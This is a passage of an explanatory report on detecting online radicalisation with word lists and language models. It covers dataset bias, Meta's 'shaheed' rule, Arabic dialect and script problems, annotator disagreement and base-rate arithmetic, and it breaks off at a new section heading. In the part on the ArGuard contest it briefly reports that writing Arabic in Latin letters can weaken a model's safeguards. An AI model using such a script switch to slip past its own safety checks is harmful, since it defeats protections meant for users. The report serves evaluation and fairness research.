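Many datasets make lexicons look more accurate than they are because their makers used keywords to build them. Nouh and colleagues took their pro-Islamic State tweets from a public dataset of about 17,000 tweets by more than 100 users. Its makers had identified supporters partly by keywords in their names, profiles and tweets, and partly by whom they followed and whether they shared images such as the Islamic State flag. For comparison, Nouh and colleagues gathered about 8,000 tweets on trending topics and removed any topics and keywords that might be connected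 to extremist views. A detector that only looked for suspicious keywords would therefore do well at telling the two sets apart.

A second experiment was fairer in this respect, because its comparison tweets were also about Islamic State. In both experiments, the program scored 100% on every measure when it used psychological profiles based largely on LIWC. Perfect scores on such a loosely defined task are suspicious. All of a user's tweets came with the same profile, so if tweets by one user appeared in both the training and the test data, the program could simply have recognised the user.

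Some studies use a lexicon to define who counts as radicalised. Nouh and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Rowe and Saif counted Twitter users as radicalised if they used more pro-Islamic State terms than anti-Islamic State terms. No test against those labels could show that the terms were a poor sign of radicalisation.

Keywords can also distort a test by hiding what a lexicon misses. *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics* re-examines 2,000 sentences from Facebook posts that were meant to test the Grievance Dictionary. Half had high dictionary scores and half were supposedly random. Every "random" sentence scored close to zero, and 985 of the 1,000 scored exactly zero. Yet annotators found at least a slight sign of one of the dictionary's 22 categories in 228 of them. Among the English sentences, they found such signs in 45% of the high scorers and 31% of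 the near-zero scorers. Most of the signs were slight or ambiguous, but the gap is small given how cleanly the dictionary's scores appear to separate the two groups.

A dataset can also be narrow in who wrote it. Rahman and colleagues report that a single Twitter user wrote 96% of the racist tweets in one widely used collection, so a classifier could do well on that collection by learning one person's habits.

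### Lexicons and trained classifiers on the same texts

Rahman and colleagues published enough counts to score their word list as a detector, though they did not do so themselves. Their test set has 946 tweets, 134 of them hateful. The first row below shows how a program would have done if it had flagged every tweet containing a listed word. The second combines their separate results for BERT, the language model, on tweets with and without such words.

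| | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 19% | 89% | 64% |
| BERT | 41% | 51% | 12% |

BERT wrongly flagged far fewer tweets than the word list but missed almost half of the hateful ones. The list is so broad that it flags two-thirds of all tweets, which is the main reason its recall is high. BERT also relied on the listed words. Its F1 score on hateful tweets was 48% when a listed word was present and 27% when none was, although only 15 hateful tweets contained no listed word.

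Davidson and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Their classifier was a logistic regression, which gives each word or phrase a weight and adds up the weights. Among tweets that all contained a Hatebase term, it identified hate speech with a precision of 44% and a recall of 61%, compared with the lexicon's precision of 5%. They trained the final version on all the tweets and then used it to label the same ones, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new tweets. The paper's headline F1 score of 90% is an average over all three labels and mostly reflects how well the classifier recognised tweets that were offensive but not hate speech.

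*From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics* makes the most direct recent comparison. For this test, the researchers drew 1,500 sentences at random, without consulting the Grievance Dictionary, and at least two native speakers checked each one for the dictionary's 22 categories. About 13% of the sentences, and 15.5% of the English ones, contained at least one category. The researchers then compared detectors by average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. They calculated it by ranking the sentences by a detector's score, noting the precision at each true case down the list, and averaging the results.

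| Detector | Random sentences | Sentences on which the dictionary was silent or nearly so |
|---|---|---|
| Grievance Dictionary | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Dictionary with rules for negation, quotation and condemnation | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3, a language model, with instructions only | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 with further training | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| Small model that read the sentence alone | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Same small model, given the whole post | 0.36 | 0.20 |
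| Small model trained on human labels | 0.40 | 0.25 |

These scores are averages across five languages because the researchers did not publish separate English scores for every detector. Simple rules that discounted a word near a "not" or a quotation mark raised the dictionary's score by only 0.02. Context helped more, especially with quotations, implied grievances and meanings that carried over from one sentence to the next. On sentences where context affected people's judgement, reading the whole post raised scores less in English (by 0.04) than in Italian (0.08) or French (0.09).

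With instructions alone, the language model Qwen3 barely beat the dictionary. A much smaller model trained on human labels did best, but its score was still modest, and it detects themes such as grievance and weaponry. The researchers warn that neither a word match nor a model's score is evidence of dangerous intent.

In *IYKYK*, further training on millions of forum posts also made a model better at grading how radical an English text was on a six-level scale. Its F1 score, averaged over the levels, rose from 57% to 62% in the best setup. This happened even though the forum posts came from white supremacists and incels, while the graded texts were mainly jihadist and alt-right.

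### What language models still get wrong

The best model in *IYKYK*, Llama 3.3, had an F1 score of 80% at recognising insider words from the incel forum and 64% for Stormfront. Fuller instructions had raised both scores by about ten percentage points. Adding example posts raised recall but lowered precision, perhaps because the prompt revealed which forum the posts came from. Examples helped much more when the model had to define a word. With ten example posts, it correctly defined 90% of the incel words and 74% of the Stormfront words, compared with 45% of the incel words without any context. The models tested date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may well do better.

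Many of the remaining errors in later tests look like the ones lexicons make. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*, Patel, Mehta and Blackburn (2025) tested eight open models on 11,315 English tweets, 17% of which were antisemitic. They got the best F1 score, 66%, from a version of Llama 3.1 by having it check for sarcasm, quotation and the writer's purpose before deciding, and by taking a majority vote over 30 answers for each tweet.

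Patel and colleagues then read 260 tweets that all eight models had got wrong. The largest group (28%) involved offensive language, a harsh tone or stereotypes, and included most of the false flags. Quotations and news reports made up another 25% and accounted for most of the missed cases. The models also flagged typing errors and a baseball player's name because they resembled a slur. Some of the errors may be due to missing context, since the people who labelled the tweets could look at pictures, links and replies that were not part of the models' input.

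Results also depend on how researchers define extremism for a model. Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026), in *Beyond the pale*, screened 200,000 English documents from Dolma, an open collection of text for training language models. They used four mid-sized models to check each document against three definitions of extremism, one from the British government and two from researchers. Llama 3.3 proved unreliable, flagging 1,356 documents under one definition but only 1,262 when prompted to flag documents that met *any* of the three.

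The most cautious model, Gemma 4, flagged between 195 and 301 documents, depending on the definition, and a second model, GPT-4o mini, then checked them. Mattheis, a specialist in extremist speech, read 30 documents that both models had flagged, ten for each definition. Ten were extremist, six were hate speech without an extremist message, four were news articles, and four were impossible to judge without knowing the local context. The rest included violent or highly partisan texts that were not extremist. Because the sample was so small, the true precision could be anywhere from about 17% to 53%.

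Nikolaev and Mattheis estimate that about one document in 2,000 contains extremist narratives or hate speech, compared with roughly half of those that passed both models, so the filtering is a large improvement on reading documents at random. They could not measure recall, because checking the discarded documents would have taken too long. The results also depended on the definition of extremism. Of the ten documents that Mattheis read, five were extremist under the British government's definition, and three and two under the two researchers' definitions.

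## What happens to a lexicon in another language?

Using an English lexicon in another language usually means rebuilding it. Translating the entries changes which texts they match, how common they are in harmless writing and how strongly they suggest extremism. Error rates from English tests are therefore a poor guide to error rates in Arabic or Urdu.

Riabi, Mouilleron and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Dataset Creation*, find that most research on detecting radical content concerns English and takes an American perspective, though they give no percentage. The few exceptions they cite, in languages such as Arabic and Indonesian, deal mainly with jihadism. Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity (2026), in *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation*, cite work showing that most hate speech datasets are also in English and that detectors do poorly in languages such as Indonesian,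 Amharic and Swahili.

### Why a translated list fails

Words in two languages rarely have the same range of meanings. English speakers use "Führer" almost only for Hitler, which could make it a useful entry in an English lexicon of neo-Nazi terms. German speakers also use it for a guide or a guidebook, and it forms part of their word for a driving licence, *Führerschein*. In Arabic, writers usually leave out the short vowels, so different words can be spelled the same way. *Using Natural Language Processing and Machine Learning to Detect Online Radicalisation* (Ibrahim, Ibrahim and Johnstone, 2025) gives the example of شعر, which can mean "poetry", "hair" or "to feel". A lexicon matches all three, although a fluent reader can tell which is meant from the rest of the sentence.

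Grammar can cause a program to miss a word. Arabic writers join small words such as "and", "with" and "their" to the word next to them, so *silah* (سلاح), "weapon", becomes *wa-bi-silahihim* (وبسلاحهم), "and with their weapon". A program that searches for *silah* as a whole word will miss this form, while one that searches for the same letters inside longer words will find it but also pick up unrelated words, just as a search for "kill" finds "skill". Many Arabic plurals also change in the middle of the word, so cutting off the ending, as English stemming does, doesn't recover the singular. The plural of *shaheed*, for example, is *shuhada*.

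Dialects add more variants. Arabic speakers read the news in Modern Standard Arabic but often write to friends in the dialect of their region. "We want" is *nurid* in the standard language, *ayzin* in Egypt, *biddna* in Syria and *bghina* in Morocco. If a lexicon contains "we want revenge" only in standard Arabic, it will miss the same sentence in the three dialects.

A word can also have several spellings, sometimes in more than one script. Many people type Arabic in Arabizi, which uses Latin letters, with numerals for sounds that English lacks. *Silah* may then appear as "silah", "slah" or "sila7". Even spellings that look identical on a screen may not match. Arabic and Persian keyboards produce different character codes for the letter for "ee" in *shaheed*, so a search for the Arabic spelling misses the Persian one.

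Loanwords carry these difficulties into other languages, and their meanings can shift. Turkish newspapers routinely use *şehit*, the Turkish form of *shaheed*, for soldiers who die on duty. Ibrahim and colleagues report that much of the radical material in the Maldives contains Arabic words written in Thaana, the script of the local language, Dhivehi. A word list in Arabic script would not match these words, and a list of ordinary Dhivehi words might not include them.

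People also mix languages within one message. Some programs identify a message's main language and apply only that language's list, so they ignore anything written in the other. Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity say that English-centred detectors tend to miss several forms of writing, including Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English.

Finally, some movements exist in only one language community. Germany's *Reichsbürger*, who deny that the Federal Republic is a legitimate state, call it "BRD GmbH", as if it were a limited company. Translating an English lexicon would not produce this phrase, so someone who knows the movement has to add it.

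Extra meanings mostly cause a lexicon to flag innocent people, while dialects, spellings and attached particles mostly cause it to miss true cases. A translated list can easily do both. Its weights may not carry over either. English speakers rated the words in the Grievance Dictionary, for example, and French or Arabic speakers might not find the translations equally suggestive of violence.

### "Shaheed" and the cost of one entry

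The best-documented case of a single word causing mistakes on a large scale is *shaheed*. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, treated it as the Arabic for "martyr", and therefore as praise. In 2023 the company asked the Oversight Board, which reviews its content decisions and which it funds through a trust, whether to continue. The Board's March 2024 opinion, *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”*, describes a much wider range of meanings. The word is connected with bearing witness, and some Muslims have it as a first name or surname. People use it for those who die performing a religious duty or serving their country, and for victims of attacks and natural disasters. The government of New Zealand used the plural for the people murdered in the Christchurch mosque shootings. Extremists also use it to glorify attackers. The word has spread well beyond Arabic, and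 the Board's *Meta Must Loosen Restriction on Online Speech in Arabic-speaking and Muslim Communities* notes that non-Muslims also use it where it is common.

Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)* (2024) explains that the company removed posts that applied the word to a "designated" person, meaning somebody on its unpublished list of dangerous individuals and organisations. The list includes everyone on certain American government lists of terrorists and drug traffickers. Meta's rule therefore worked much like a lexicon that required two matches, one for the word and one for a name. Meta normally allows posts about designated people if they report news, discuss the person neutrally or condemn the person, but it did not apply these exceptions to *shaheed*. Each removal counted as a severe strike, which could get an account suspended. The company told the Oversight Board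 that the word probably accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms.

Requiring a name as well as the word did not prevent mistakes. In one of the Oversight Board's examples, a resident complains about the condition of a road named after a designated person, with *shaheed* in the road's name. In another, a government announces a designated person's death and uses the customary honorific. Meta's rule required removing both posts. In a third example, someone calls a relative killed by terrorists *shaheed* and condemns the killers by name. The rule allowed this post, but a moderator or a program could easily remove it by mistake because it contains both the word and a designated name.

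After Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023 and Israel began its military campaign in Gaza, researchers working for the Oversight Board reviewed more than 12,000 public posts that used the word *shaheed*. Only two supported Hamas. Nearly all the others described Palestinian casualties, and many came from people in mourning. A program that flagged every post as support for Hamas would have had a precision of about 0.02%. This is good evidence against using *shaheed* on its own as a lexicon entry, but it is not the error rate of Meta's rule, because most of the posts did not mention a designated person and the researchers could not see posts that Meta had already removed.

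A majority of the Board recommended that Meta remove a post that calls a designated person *shaheed* only if it breaks another rule or contains one of three signals of violence: a picture of a weapon, a statement about carrying or using a weapon, or a reference to an event that Meta has designated, such as a terrorist attack. The exceptions for news, neutral discussion and condemnation should still apply. Meta had proposed six signals, but the majority considered some of them, such as military language, too broad. A minority preferred to keep the ban or to allow the word only where an exception clearly applied. Some of them argued that terrorist organisations use the word to recruit. Others pointed out that nobody had adequate data on how much harm the word caused or how many harmless posts Meta was removing, and preferred to err on the side of safety.

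The minority's second option would have required moderators to judge the purpose of each post before anything else. Meta said this would take much more human review and cause substantially more errors. Anyone who tries to repair a lexicon faces the same problem. Looking for a second signal is easy to automate, but deciding whether somebody is mourning, reporting or celebrating requires understanding the whole post.

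Meta tested the Board's version on a sample of real posts and agreed in July 2024 to adopt it in full. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) compares March to August 2024, before the change, with October 2024 to April 2025, after it. The daily number of posts that contained *shaheed* and had more than 50,000 views rose by 19.5%. Meta's *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse* (2025) cites this figure as the impact of the new policy. The increase suggests that more people could use the word without losing their posts, but some of it may have come from events in the news. The count also does not show how many of the additional posts glorified terrorists, so it does not measure the policy's accuracy.

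The Oversight Board also asked Meta to publish the precision and recall of its classifiers so that people could compare them across languages. Meta replied that it would continue to assess its classifiers but did not intend to collect and share these figures. Without them, outsiders cannot check whether the new rule works equally well in Arabic, Urdu and Turkish. The Board warned Meta not to apply its conclusions automatically to the English word "martyr", which has a narrower range of meanings.

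### Too many removals in Arabic, too few in Hebrew

A company can also treat users unequally by building a tool for one language and not for another. Allison-Hope, Vaughan and Andersen (2022), in *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine*, examined how Meta moderated Arabic and Hebrew content during the violence of May 2021. Meta commissioned the review from their organisation, BSR, which advises companies on human rights and sustainability.

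BSR found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user. Meta's systems also flagged possible violations in Arabic at a much higher rate before anyone reported them. BSR attributes this largely to Meta's rules, which incorporated legal obligations concerning designated terrorist organisations, and to Meta having a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. More content that broke the rules stayed online in Hebrew, partly because of the missing classifier and partly because Meta had lost Hebrew-speaking staff and contractors in the preceding weeks. Both kinds of error occurred in both languages, as some Arabic posts that praised Hamas stayed up and some Israelis had harmless posts removed.

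A contractor's employee mistakenly added #AlAqsa to Meta's list of blocked hashtags while copying entries from a US Treasury list that included the Al-Aqsa Brigade, an armed group. Meta then hid the hashtag from search results. Users were mostly using it to write about the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem, one of the holiest sites in Islam, which Israeli police had entered a few days earlier. Someone who knew the region would probably have noticed the mistake immediately.

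Dialect may also have contributed. BSR suspected that Meta's Arabic classifiers made more errors on Palestinian Arabic and that Meta sent some posts to moderators who did not understand the writer's dialect, and it asked Meta to investigate both. Meta (2025) reports that since November 2024 a new system has detected the dialect of Arabic posts and given priority to moderators likely to understand it. Meta expects fewer errors but has not published error rates from before and after the change.

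BSR published no error rates either, because Meta's data did not meet its standard for detailed disclosure, and no one knew how much content in each language broke the rules. A higher removal rate in Arabic would not by itself prove unfairness if Arabic posts broke the rules more often. BSR's case for unequal treatment is based on the posts that Meta wrongly removed and the lack of a Hebrew classifier.

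### Building a detector for Dhivehi

About 400,000 people speak Dhivehi as their first language. According to *Detection of online radicalisation in the Maldivian language, Dhivehi*, a thesis on the same research as the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, there were no known language tools or datasets for detecting radicalisation in Dhivehi. Three subject-matter experts helped the researchers assemble and check 162 radical and 162 non-radical texts and draw up a list of radical words. The researchers also interviewed people who had been radicalised and had left extremism by themselves, and used the interviews to improve the texts and the word list.

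The best program was a naive Bayes classifier, the same simple method that van der Vegt and colleagues used with the Grievance Dictionary. It had a precision of 85% and a recall of 93%. When Ibrahim and colleagues gave the classifier a count of the words the experts had identified, its performance improved by 9.57%. This is some of the best evidence for keeping a word list alongside a trained classifier, at least where labelled texts are scarce. A program can't learn a movement's vocabulary from a few hundred examples, and an expert can supply some of the missing words.

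The team also used a local definition of radicalisation, from the Maldivian counter-terrorism centre, that covers violent advocacy and "blatant disrespect" for the constitution and for social norms. Some texts might therefore count as radical in the Maldives but not elsewhere. The first author is affiliated with the country's defence force, so the labels may partly reflect the state's view of radicalisation, which a company using the dataset would then adopt.

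The figures are uncertain. Sampling error alone would be nearly four percentage points either way on the reported accuracy of 88%, even if all 324 texts had been used as test cases. Half of the texts were radical, a far higher share than in real conversations.

### When readers disagree about the same post

Testing a detector in any language requires someone to decide which texts are radical. Riabi and colleagues studied how much these decisions vary. Their dataset contains 2,650 English, 2,650 French and 2,499 Arabic posts from social media, Telegram and forums. A specialist contractor found the posts by keyword and labelled each one on a six-level scale for radicalisation and a five-level scale for how strongly it calls for action. Two linguists then relabelled the French posts and a large sample of the English ones. The researchers gave them loose instructions so that differences in judgement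 would show.

They measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two people agree on 60% of posts and would agree on 40% by chance, kappa is (0.6 − 0.4) ÷ (1 − 0.4), or 0.33.

| | French | English |
|---|---|---|
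| Radicalisation level | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Call for action | 0.43 | 0.13 |

Both linguists were native French speakers who were fluent in English, which may explain some of the difference. The posts themselves probably mattered too, since the linguists found the English ones much cruder and more violent in tone. When they labelled posts generated by a language model, their agreement on radicalisation was almost the same in English (0.51) as in French (0.54). The comparison is rough because the researchers used a different version of kappa for the generated posts, but it suggests that fluency is not enough to understand real extremist slang.

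These disagreements have a large effect on measured accuracy. Riabi and colleagues tested a French classifier that had been trained on the contractor's labels. Its F1 score, averaged over the five levels of call for action, was 66% against the contractor's labels but 53% against the majority view of the contractor and the two linguists. Only the contractor labelled the Arabic posts.

Riabi and colleagues also tested for bias. They had a language model write posts in the voice of invented people who differed in traits such as ethnicity, religion and job, and the linguists labelled the results. The researchers then calculated the share of each group's posts that a classifier rated as containing no call for action. In English, the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest shares was 46 percentage points for ethnicity, 45 for nationality and 32 for religion, but only 6 for gender. In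 French, the largest gaps were for job (60) and place of residence (55).

Some of these gaps could be legitimate if the language model wrote more aggressive posts for some groups than for others. A second measure allows for this by comparing error rates across groups, using the linguists' labels as the truth. On this measure, the gap for ethnicity was 68 points in English and 35 in French. The linguists noticed that the artificial posts sometimes relied on stereotyped keywords, so these figures are a poor estimate of bias against real people. They still suggest that a classifier's results can be even across groups for one characteristic and very uneven for another, and that the pattern can differ between languages.

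### Do language models remove the problem?

A language model can learn several spellings and dialects from examples, and can use the rest of a sentence to infer which sense of a word the writer meant. How well it does both depends largely on the examples available in each language.

Riabi and colleagues fine-tuned XLM-T, a model pretrained on 200 million tweets in more than 30 languages. The table gives its average F1 scores for recognising the level of call for action.

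| Training | English | French | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each language separately | 65% | 66% | 59% |
| All three together, with one shared final layer | 64% | 61% | 57% |
| All three together, with a separate final layer for each language | 67% | 69% | 59% |

Sharing everything across languages except the model's final layer, which turns what it has learned into a decision, gave the best results, but the improvement over training each language separately was small compared with the variation between runs. Using the same final layer for all three languages gave the worst results. The lower scores for Arabic may not be due to the language alone, because most of the Arabic posts were jihadist while most of the English and French ones were far-right.

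More recent work shows that trained models can accurately detect harmful prompts in Arabic when they have enough data. *ArGuard Shared Task* (Alam, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which teams built detectors for harmful prompts to language models. The training set contained 16,833 prompts in standard Arabic and five dialects: Syrian, Egyptian, Algerian, Palestinian and Moroccan. The best system had an average F1 score of 98.4% at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones, even though about 80% of the training prompts were unsafe, compared with about half of the test prompts.

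Naming the type of harm was harder, and the best score was 79%. The test labels may explain part of the shortfall, because the organisers had combined two datasets whose categories did not all match exactly. For example, they converted "explicit content" in one dataset to "harassment" in the other.

The contest covered seven types of harm, but not extremism. Prompts counted as unsafe if they expressed harmful intent, openly or indirectly, so a prompt could discuss a sensitive subject and still count as safe. An at-risk user may never ask for anything harmful, so a high score in the contest does not show that a detector would identify such a user. The headline scores also combine all the dialects, although Alam and colleagues cite separate research showing that safety performance varies by dialect and type of harm, and that writing Arabic in Latin letters can weaken a model's safeguards.

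A company could instead translate every message into English and run its English detector on the translation. Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity report that this can work well for hate speech but may lose the social and cultural context. For example, suppose a user writes in Arabic, "Tomorrow we are visiting the grave of my cousin, the *shaheed*." A translation program will probably choose "martyr", and an English lexicon may then flag the word because it is rare in English family conversation. That translation rests on the same assumption as Meta's old rule, and it removes the original word before the English detector runs. A model that processes the original Arabic might recognise an ordinary expression of grief.

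Language models therefore solve much of the problem of spelling, grammar and vocabulary in languages with plenty of data, but they help less where data are scarce. The Arabic contest had about 50 times as many training prompts as there are labelled texts in Dhivehi. A model may have learned some Dhivehi in its general training, but a company would need local readers to test how well it handles Maldivian extremism.

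### One threshold, unequal errors

If a detector works better in one language than in another, applying the same threshold to everyone treats people unequally. Suppose a company flags any user who scores four points or more, and the false-positive rate is 1% for English speakers and 4% for Arabic speakers. The gap could arise because ordinary religious expressions in Arabic match entries on the list.

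| | English speakers | Arabic speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Users who are not at risk | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 4% |
| Users wrongly flagged | 1,000 | 4,000 |

An innocent Arabic speaker is four times as likely to be flagged as an innocent English speaker. The company may not notice if it calculates only one rate for all its users. If 90% of innocent users write in English and 10% in Arabic, the overall rate is 1.3%, which looks close to the English rate of 1%. The Oversight Board similarly criticised Meta for measuring accuracy, at the time, only across a whole policy area, which could hide poor results for a single word such as *shaheed*.

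The company could raise the threshold for Arabic to six points. Suppose this lowers the Arabic false-positive rate to 1% but lowers recall from 60% to 40%, while recall in English stays at 60%. Innocent people in both groups are now equally likely to be flagged, but the system misses more of the Arabic speakers who might need help. Changing the threshold cannot remove both inequalities unless the detector distinguishes at-risk users from innocent ones equally well in each language. Otherwise the company has to improve the Arabic detector or decide which inequality is worse.

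When a language has no detector at all, as with Hebrew when Meta lacked a classifier for it, the imbalance is reversed. The system doesn't falsely flag speakers of that language, but it also misses those who are at risk.

Apart from any legal duty not to discriminate, unequal errors could contribute to the radicalisation the system is meant to prevent. The Oversight Board cites the United Nations Development Programme, which lists exclusion and perceived injustice among the causes of violent extremism. The Board worried that Meta's rule on *shaheed* might deepen some communities' sense of exclusion and so be counterproductive. Nobody has shown that mistaken removals or flags radicalise people, but the possibility is a reason to take the errors seriously.

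### How to test each language separately

To measure the false-positive rate, a company needs a random sample of users in each language, including users the lexicon did not flag. Sampling by keyword would miss people who use dialects and spellings that the list lacks. At least two people who know the local dialect should label each case without seeing the lexicon's score, and the company should report how often they agree. It should also choose the threshold for flagging on one set of users and test it on another.

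The required sample depends on how precise the answer has to be. To estimate a rate *p* to within a margin *m*, with 95% confidence, a tester needs roughly:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ m²

For a false-positive rate of about 1% and a margin of half a percentage point, this gives 1.96² × 0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 0.005², or about 1,500 innocent users. The next table gives approximate figures for other purposes. Its two comparisons assume the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

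| Purpose | Sample needed in each language |
|---|---|
| Estimate a false-positive rate of about 1%, to within 0.5 points | 1,500 innocent users |
| Estimate a false-positive rate of about 4%, to within 0.5 points | 5,900 innocent users |
| Detect a difference between 1% and 4% | 420 innocent users |
| Detect a difference between 1% and 2% | 2,300 innocent users |
| Estimate a recall of about 80%, to within 5 points | 250 true cases |

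A fairly small sample is therefore enough to find large differences. The company needs more users if it wants a separate result for every dialect. Testing Standard Arabic and the five dialects in the ArGuard contest would take about 9,000 users for the first row alone. The sample has to consist of different people, not many messages from a few.

Recall is much harder to measure because true cases are rare. If one user in 1,000 were at risk, a random sample would need about 250,000 users to contain 250 true cases. That is more than half of all native Dhivehi speakers. In a small language, a company would have to ask local experts to collect or write test conversations, including harmless ones that use the same words. Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity describe HateCheck, a comparable set of tests for hate speech that covers ten languages and relies on native speakers. Such tests can show that a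 detector fails on a particular dialect, spelling or quotation, but not what share of real at-risk users it would find, because experts can only write the cases they think of.

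## Why are most flags wrong when few users are at risk?

At-risk users are so rare that wrongly flagging even a small share of the other users can produce far more false flags than there are at-risk users. Suppose 100 of a company's one million users are at risk, and a detector has 98% recall and 99% specificity. It finds 98 of the at-risk users and wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,900, or 9,999 people.

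| | Flag | No flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At risk | 98 | 2 | 100 |
| Not at risk | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,097 | 989,903 | 1,000,000 |

Only 98 of the 10,097 flags are correct, so precision is about 1% even though specificity is 99%. The detector is still fairly accurate. Its error rates are close to those van der Vegt and colleagues achieved when distinguishing terrorists' manifestos from ordinary posts, and far lower than those they got on unfamiliar forums.

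### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer without a table:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

With the numbers above, this is (0.98 × 0.0001) ÷ (0.98 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999), or 0.0097. The rule can also be written in odds, which separates the detector's contribution from the base rate's:

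odds that a flag is correct = (base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)) × (recall ÷ false-positive rate)

Before any flag, the odds that a user is at risk are 1 to 9,999. A flag multiplies those odds by 0.98 ÷ 0.01, or 98, making them 98 to 9,999. The flag is informative, but because so few users are at risk to begin with, it raises the chance that the user is at risk only from one in 10,000 to about one in 100.

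Better recall would hardly improve precision. A detector that found all 100 at-risk users would add only two correct flags, and its precision would still be about 1%. Halving the false-positive rate would nearly double precision, to 1.9%. For half the flags to be correct, the detector could make only 98 false flags, a false-positive rate of about one in 10,000. For nine in ten to be correct, the rate would have to be about one in 92,000.

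Even checking that a detector was this good would be hard. Measuring a false-positive rate of one in 10,000 to within half its value takes about 150,000 innocent users, according to the sample-size formula given for testing each language.

Suppose the company instead raises the threshold, which lowers the false-positive rate to one in 10,000 and recall to 30%. The detector now makes 30 correct flags and 100 false ones. Precision is a respectable 23%, but the detector misses 70 of the 100 at-risk users, probably including most of those whose language is not yet openly extreme.

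### Nobody knows the base rate

The figure of 100 at-risk users in a million is an assumption. The true number is unknown and depends on how broadly the company defines radicalisation. The next table shows results for the same detector at different base rates.

| At-risk users per million | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 98,000 | 9,000 | 92% |
| 10,000 | 9,800 | 9,900 | 50% |
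| 1,000 | 980 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 100 | 98 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 10 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |

Precision falls from 92% to 0.1% as the share of users at risk shrinks, even though the detector's error rates stay the same. The Dhivehi classifier's precision of 85% is therefore very weak evidence of how well it would do in ordinary use.

The base rate for terrorism itself is far lower than any in the table. In *The Implication of Terrorism’s Extremely Low Base Rate*, Sageman (2021), a forensic psychiatrist and former CIA officer, puts it at about three new "global neojihadis" per 100 million people per year in Western countries. He concludes that any attempt to detect them from imperfect indicators will produce many false positives. At his base rate, the detector above would make about 340,000 flags for each correct one.

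The Intercept (2017) describes an earlier example of Sageman's, in which police forces across the West apply a profile to 25 million Muslims to catch the 22 terrorists who emerge each year. The profile identifies all 22 and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else, but the police still jail 250,000 people by mistake. Searching only among Muslims raises the base rate about thirtyfold over that of the whole population, but only about one arrest in 11,000 is correct. Everyone wrongly arrested is Muslim, and Sageman argues that harm on this scale feeds the alienation that fosters political violence.

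These figures are too pessimistic for a company that wants to find at-risk users, because many more people adopt extremist beliefs than become terrorists. They apply more directly to a company that justifies flagging users as a way to stop attacks.

### The nearest figures from a chatbot

The closest published estimates for chatbot users concern mental health and come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). According to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*, the company estimated that in a given week 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% show signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares amount to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

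If at-risk users were as common as either group, about 6% or 13% of the flags from the detector above would be correct. That would be much better than 1%, but most flags would still be wrong. There is no particular reason to expect radicalisation to be as common as suicidal planning.

The shares of messages were lower, at 0.01% for psychosis or mania and 0.05% for suicidal planning, because even a user in crisis writes about other things. The 0.01% figure matches the base rate in the first example, so a company that flagged single messages with the same error rates would again have a precision of about 1%, even though psychosis or mania affects seven users in 10,000.

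OpenAI cautions that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the estimates considerably. False positives are one reason. A detector that wrongly flagged seven in every 10,000 users would give a prevalence of 0.07% even if no user had psychosis. A company could make the same mistake about radicalisation if it published the share of users its lexicon flagged as an estimate of the share at risk. In the first example, it would report that 1% of its users were at risk, about 100 times the true figure.

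### Errors build up over many messages

So far we have assumed that the detector checks each user once. If it scans every message instead, an innocent user's chance of being flagged grows with each message. If it wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 innocent messages and the errors are independent, that user's chance of at least one flag is about 10% after 100 messages and 63% after 1,000 (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

A regular user can send 1,000 messages within a few months. To keep the chance of wrongly flagging such a user down to 1%, the program could wrongly flag only about one in 100,000 messages. For half of flagged users to be at risk, at the base rate in the first example, it could wrongly flag only about one message in ten million.

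Acting only when a user has collected, say, five flags works well if errors are independent, but less well if they fall repeatedly on the same people. Suppose the filter wrongly flags an average of one in 1,000 messages from innocent users. With independent errors, only 0.4% of these users reach five flags in 1,000 messages. But if all the errors fall on 5% of them, such as novelists, history teachers and people who follow the news from a war, each person in that group can expect about 20 false flags in 1,000 messages.

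| Innocent users flagged after 1,000 messages | Independent errors | Errors concentrated in 5% of users |
|---|---|---|
| At least one flagged message | 63% | 5% |
| At least five flagged messages | 0.4% | 5% |

When false flags are concentrated among a few users, the simple rule does less harm than the standard calculation suggests, but the five-flag rule becomes almost useless. A history teacher with 20 false flags looks more suspicious than one with a single false flag, even though every flag has the same innocent cause. A company cannot tell from the error rate for messages whether its false flags are concentrated, so it has to count each user's flags.

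### Common traits make weak evidence

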